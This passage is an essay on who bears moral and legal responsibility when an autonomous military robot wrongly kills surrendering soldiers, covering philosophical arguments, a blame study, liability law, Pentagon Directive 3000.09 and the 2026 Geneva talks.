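| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
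| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Protect some people fully and the rest partly | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than the second but is objectionable because it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Under the fourth policy, the benefits are unequal, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think good robots would be like the fourth policy. The army's own soldiers would no longer face the risk of combat, and the enemy's civilians would face less risk than human soldiers would impose.

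They hold that an occasional wrongful death for which nobody is to blame doesn't make it wrong to use military robots, provided that the robots put enemy non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would and that this risk is as low as is technically feasible.

Simpson and Müller simplify by dividing people into combatants, who have no complaint about an attack, and non-combatants, who do. The five men in the valley complicate this division, because soldiers who surrender move from the first group to the second. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians and 10 surrendering soldiers in a campaign, while robots would wrongly kill 60 civilians and 25 surrendering soldiers. The total falls from 110 to 85, but surrendering soldiers are worse off, like the million people under the third policy. Simpson and Müller's reasoning would then count against the robots until they got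 better at recognising surrender.

### Sparrow's answers

Sparrow already answers some of these replies in his 2007 paper. He considers the suggestion that a commander remains responsible for what a reliable weapon does, and points out that a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. That reliability doesn't put the commander in control of the child. So for Sparrow, a low error rate doesn't close the responsibility gap.

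He also expects armies to hold the commanding officer responsible anyway. He thinks this protects the enemy's right to have someone answer for the deaths, but at the risk of treating the officer unjustly.

He made a somewhat different argument in *Robots and respect*. In a passage Himmelreich quotes, he suggested that even a machine that isn't a full moral agent might have enough agency to interfere with the "transmission" of its operator's intention. A shell carries out the gunner's decision, whereas the robot in the valley came between the captain's order and the killing. A response to the paper in the same journal argues that this supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

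The example of the child assassin seems to weaken his argument. Most people would blame the adult who sent the child, however reliable the child was, because sending a child to kill is wrong in itself. But the dispute is over whether sending a well-tested robot is also wrong in itself.

Sparrow's first premise also has an odd consequence for armies that become more careful. Suppose an army's robots wrongly kill 20 people in a year, and investigators trace 15 of the deaths to careless engineers or officers. The army dismisses them and improves its testing, and the next year its robots wrongly kill five people through nobody's fault. Someone was to blame for most of the deaths in the first year but for none in the second, so his condition seems to rule out the robots only after the army has made them safer. He could reply that the army should use neither version. But if the alternative is human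 soldiers who would wrongly kill 30 people, the 25 people whom the safer robots would spare have a strong objection to that reply.

### Whom people blame

Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, tested how people judge a robot that kills. In their study, 199 paid online participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train will kill the four miners on board unless it moves to a side track, where it will kill a single miner and slow down. Either a repairman or a repair robot has to decide, depending on the version. Participants learned what the repairman or robot had done, said whether it was morally wrong, and rated the blame it deserved from 0 to 100.

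The results differed from those of an earlier study by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, in which the single miner's death was a side effect of saving the others. In the new version, the train slowed because it hit him.

| Study and agent | Called diverting wrong | Called doing nothing wrong | Blame for diverting | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study, human | 49% | 15% | 60 | 12 |
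| Earlier study, robot | 13% | 30% | 40 | 29 |
| New study, human and robot combined | 36% | 16% | 41.6 | 21.5 |

Participants in the earlier study were much more willing to let a robot than a human sacrifice one person for several, but those in the new study judged the two about equally. Scheutz and Malle suspect that using a death as a means caused the difference, but they couldn't be sure because they had also changed the wording to stress saving lives.

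The order of the questions also mattered. Of the participants who judged the robot first, 33 per cent called its decision to divert the train wrong, compared with 24 per cent of those who had just judged a human who did the same thing.

The experiment is only loosely relevant to war. Its robot was a repair machine that killed one person to save four, whereas the robot in the valley saved nobody. Participants also rated only the repairman or the robot, not its manufacturer or employer, so the results don't show whether blaming a robot makes people blame the humans behind it less. To test this, researchers could have one group read about the killing in the valley and rate the robot, the engineers, the captain and the ministry. A second group would read the same story with a human soldier in place of the robot.

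The participants gave the robot some blame, which counts against the claim that nobody could take a machine's responsibility seriously. But some may have been rating how much the robot contributed to the death, not whether it deserved punishment. Even if most people would blame a robot, that wouldn't show that the blame was justified.

### Schwarz on the wrong question

In her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 28 September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz notes that scholars have written a great deal about the responsibility gap without resolving it in a way that takes wider moral responsibility seriously. Attention has instead gone to "responsible AI", which in practice largely means designing systems to meet legal requirements. She objects to this focus because not everything lawful is ethical.

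Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to other people, including everyone affected by the use of force, and regarding them as humans rather than data points. Nobody can build that relationship into a weapon. She wants people to ask whether their present actions are likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of asking what would make instruments of violence legally compliant.

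If engineers taught the patrol robot to recognise stretchers, it would comply with the law more often. But the army might then send the robot into ten valleys instead of one, or start a war it would have avoided if its own soldiers had been at risk. An inquiry into the five deaths would probably never consider those effects. Simpson and Müller also take seriously the worry that such weapons make war more likely, and say meeting their two conditions isn't enough to justify using the weapons.

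Schwarz's question doesn't replace the older ones. Predicting whether a weapon will make the world more violent is much harder than finding out who skipped a test, and a government can easily persuade itself that its own weapons keep the peace. The families of the five men would still want to know who sent the robot and why it fired.

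## How law and military policy assign responsibility

The families of the five men in the valley could seek answers in several kinds of legal proceeding. Lin and colleagues thought that responsibility for unlawful or unintended harm might fall on anyone from the manufacturer to the field commander, or even on the machine. A court would only have to decide whether the evidence proved certain facts, not settle the philosophical dispute over the responsibility gap. Those facts differ between compensation claims, criminal charges and disputes between states.

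### Suing the makers and the army

To win a negligence claim, the families would have to prove that a defendant owed the men a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their deaths. Under product liability, they may not have to prove carelessness if they can show that the robot was defective.

The robot matched its design, so the families couldn't blame a fault in one unit, such as a loose camera. They would have to challenge the design itself, and American courts often expect proof that a reasonable alternative existed. The log would help, because it shows that a surrender threshold of 2 per cent instead of 5 would have saved the men. The maker could reply that a robot with the lower threshold would also have held fire against many real attackers. The families would need the test data to answer that.

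They could also argue that the maker failed to warn the army, if it knew that the robot sometimes confused carried objects with weapons.

A claim that the design was defective is harder to prove when the robot makes its own assessment. In the depot case, an expert witness could point to the missing rule about people who can't raise their hands. In the valley case, the expert would need the trained network, the training images and the test records. The maker might withhold these as trade secrets, and the army might withhold them as military secrets. The maker would also cite the 3,000 clean trials as evidence of reasonable care.

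Courts can divide fault among several defendants. Suppose a court awards the families $1 million and finds the software maker 50 per cent at fault, the company that supplied the training images 30 per cent and the army 20 per cent. If the army is immune and the other two each pay only their own share, the families receive $800,000. Under joint and several liability, which some legal systems use, the families may be able to collect the full $1 million from the software maker.

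Immunity can also defeat the entire claim. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. American law shields wartime combat activities from such suits, so in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both without a trial on whether Aegis was defective.

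American contractors have a further defence against design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A learned classifier complicates this defence. An army can specify the thickness of armour to the millimetre, but a requirement to "recognise people who are surrendering" leaves most of the design to the training process, and a lawyer could argue that it isn't reasonably precise.

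### Prosecuting the person who ordered the attack

A criminal court would also have to consider what the accused knew and intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, killing a combatant who has surrendered is a war crime, but prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge. It is enough that the accused knew the death would follow in the ordinary course of events.

The captain ordered an attack on enemy soldiers without knowing that five of them would surrender. She accepted a small risk of a wrongful killing but didn't know that one would happen. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but a risk of 1 in 2,000 per engagement would be hard to call reckless. Her own country could still charge her with a lesser offence, such as dereliction of duty, if she had ignored the army's limits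 on where to use the robot.

Senior officials could be fairly sure that some robot would wrongly kill someone. Prosecutors would struggle to use that knowledge to prove an official guilty of a particular killing, because the same is true of almost any weapon that an army uses thousands of times.

A programmer who deliberately made the software ignore surrender would be a more obvious defendant, but prosecutors would still have to connect these deaths to code she wrote, perhaps years before the war.

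An honest commander can say in her defence that she relied on a tested robot's assessment, but that assessment can also help convict a dishonest commander. When the armed vehicle detects eleven people in a house, it pauses and asks its supervisor to confirm the order. If he confirms it and the log survives, prosecutors have a record of what he knew at the time, which an ordinary missile would not have left.

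### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty because they failed to stop the crimes of others. For a military commander, the International Criminal Court's statute requires prosecutors to prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
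- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it for investigation; and
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

Command responsibility requires that someone under the commander committed a crime, which makes it hard to apply to robots, even though its "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than intent. A robot has no intent in the legal sense, so when it kills five surrendering men by mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The doctrine would apply normally if a sergeant had used the robot to murder prisoners.

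Legislators could extend the doctrine of command responsibility by making it an offence for commanders to keep using a robot after they know, or have reason to know, that it attacks protected people. Commanders would then be liable for their own conduct, so prosecutors wouldn't need to attribute a guilty mind to the robot.

This criminal doctrine is narrower than the US Army rule that commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Under that rule, the Army can relieve a captain of command without convicting her of a crime.

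### The responsibility of the state

A state is internationally responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is fairly easy in the valley case because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The robot isn't a member, but the captain who sent it and the officers who approved it are, so their acts can be attributed to the state without identifying which of them was careless.

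Proving a breach is harder, because an honest and reasonable mistake about a target may not violate the law. Lawyers judge such mistakes by the information available to the attacker at the time. The captain knew nothing about the stretcher, but the robot had images of it and had calculated a 3 per cent chance of surrender. It is unclear whether information held only in the robot's software should count as available to the attacker. If it doesn't, an army could reduce its legal exposure by telling its officers less.

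Victims usually can't sue a foreign state over its conduct in war, so their own government has to take up the case. Iran brought such a case over the airliner at the International Court of Justice. In 1996, before the court had ruled, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. State responsibility can therefore lead to compensation without proof of an individual's guilt, but it depends on a government willing to press the claim.

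### Robots as legal quasi-agents

Lin and colleagues also considered treating robots as legal quasi-agents, with a status between a tool and a person, and linked this to diminished responsibility. The law already has several intermediate positions. A young child who breaks a window bears less responsibility than an adult. An employee can act on behalf of an employer, who then must pay for the employee's mistakes at work. A company can own property and owe damages, though it has no mind.

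If the law treated the robot in the valley like an employee, the army would pay for its mistakes, and the families wouldn't have to prove that any officer was careless. If the law treated it like a company, the robot could hold an insurance fund that paid the families directly.

The comparison with a child is the weakest. Courts reduce a child's responsibility because the child only partly understands what he has done, but the robot doesn't understand at all that killing these men was wrong. If a court gave the robot 30 per cent of the blame, the people who built and used it would in practice bear only the other 70 per cent.

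Punishing a robot also makes little sense. Suppose 500 robots run the same software and one of them shoots the men on the stretcher. Dismantling that robot leaves 499 with the same fault. Correcting the software on all 500 would protect people, but engineers would do that after any malfunction, so it would be a repair rather than a punishment.

Legislators can also get the benefits of a new legal status for robots without creating one. Many legal systems already hold keepers of dangerous animals liable for injuries without proof of carelessness, and they could apply a similar rule to armies. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, told diplomats in March that it welcomed a paragraph in their draft text under which nobody could transfer responsibility or accountability to a machine. That wording wouldn't prevent an insurance fund, but it would stop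 a general from blaming the robot.

### Getting a signature before the mission

Investigations would be easier if someone had accepted responsibility beforehand. In Arkin's design for a responsibility advisor, a named person would review each authorisation to use lethal force before a mission, accept responsibility for it and write down a justification.

In the valley, the captain might have accepted the authorisation to attack enemy soldiers and written that their patrols had been shelling a nearby road. Investigators could later check whether this was true and whether it justified the attack. The entry would not make her responsible for the 5 per cent threshold, which somebody else had chosen long before. To cover that decision, the advisor would also need a signature from whoever set the threshold.

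Written justification could also become a formality. A tired officer who has to justify forty authorisations overnight may paste the same sentence into all of them, and her signature would then not prove that she had thought about any of the attacks.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more elaborate mechanism called an advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what treatment doctors should give her if she can no longer decide for herself. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants commanders to make their decisions about an autonomous weapon before an operation, because events during it may move too fast for them to follow.

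Preparation matters more than the signature. The people responsible would work with the weapon during development, simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that humans would answer for its use. Simulations could slow down a very fast system so that people could examine each decision, or speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a months-long patrol, so that they didn't have to watch it in real time. People would study a swarm's decisions and limits in advance because they couldn't follow every machine at once.

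The directive would serve as an explicit contract that investigators could compare with the robot's behaviour after an incident. If the captain had signed a directive that excluded places where soldiers were likely to surrender, then sent the robot to one, her fault would be easy to prove. If the directive had covered the valley and nobody had thought of stretchers, the contract would help much less. On Devitt's own account, people aren't morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, and a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. She leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such contracts, and doesn't specify the legal requirements a directive would have to meet.

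The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient's directive gets much of its authority from concerning her own body. People who never agreed to a commander's directive are subject to its risks. The commander's signature can't make those risks acceptable, though it can show that she took responsibility for them.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that an operator can override.

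The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify a level or require a person to approve each target. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and comply with the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

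The directive requires an autonomous weapon to work within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Some supervised systems that defend ships or bases are exempt from this approval process as long as they don't select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the legal review.

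The 2023 version does not exempt robots with a good ethical governor from human judgement. A governor could help a weapon pass its tests, and it could be the only check for civilians in the last seconds before an attack. The policy therefore allows software to do much of the checking, as long as people have judged how, when and where to use the weapon.

The directive is an internal policy, so foreign victims can't sue under it. It would help them mainly as evidence. If officials had skipped a required test, a prosecutor or inquiry could use the omission to show that the officials had not met their own standard of care.

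### The text that governments approved in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus. In 2018, the convention's group of government experts on autonomous weapons concluded that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*.

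The group adopted a much fuller report in September 2026. The official date is 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The text is not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to governments the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript and not an official record, he listed these elements:

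- a description of the weapons that the text covers;
- confirmation that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects; and
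- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair also explained that a particular formation picked out by soldiers is a specific group of targets. If soldiers give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, the text covers the weapon.

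The text lost some of its most useful provisions for investigators late in the talks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have mattered in the valley, where the families' case depends on finding out who set the threshold and what the robot detected.

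A later draft also omits a duty on states. The GGE on LAWS's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included a duty to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair said he had removed a paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria's delegate regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had covered manufacturing, among other things.

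### What "control and human judgment" means

The requirement of human judgement was the most contested part. The final talks changed the drafts' phrase "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because it thought the old wording suggested continuous human control of the weapon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel's delegate said people might exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

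In the same debate, Singapore's delegate pointed out that a person can't intervene meaningfully when an air-defence weapon has only seconds to respond. The Red Cross agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control might become merely remote or procedural. Panama said human control was also necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

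Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

Israel's reading comes closest to letting software replace human judgement. Under operational morality, a drone carries out a judgement its designers made in advance, such as never to attack a vehicle with a red cross. When a robot works out for itself whether eight civilian deaths would be excessive, it is harder to call the result a human judgement, because no person has judged that attack. A government could argue that the designers' judgement covers every result of the procedure they wrote, but then almost any autonomous weapon would satisfy the requirement for human judgement.

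None of these delegations proposed that a machine's own moral or legal assessment could replace human judgement. The British delegate said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a weapon might need, but she called it critical to keep human judgement in applying the law. On that view, an ethical governor could be one of the controls, but a person would still have to judge whether the weapon's expected effects were lawful.

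Even Russia, which sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks these weapons can reduce harm, accepts that human control is important for compliance. It wants each state to decide what form that control takes, according to the United Nations transcript of the chair's September meeting with governments.

### The Review Conference in November

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, governments then had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under the consensus rule, one objection would have been enough to block the plan.

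The conference gave the expert group two more years to prepare an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

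The mandate places no new duty on a commander, designer or manufacturer. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons. If a robot kills surrendering soldiers before governments agree on binding rules, the soldiers' families will have to rely on that law and on national courts, subject to the immunity rules that stopped the *Koohi* case before trial.
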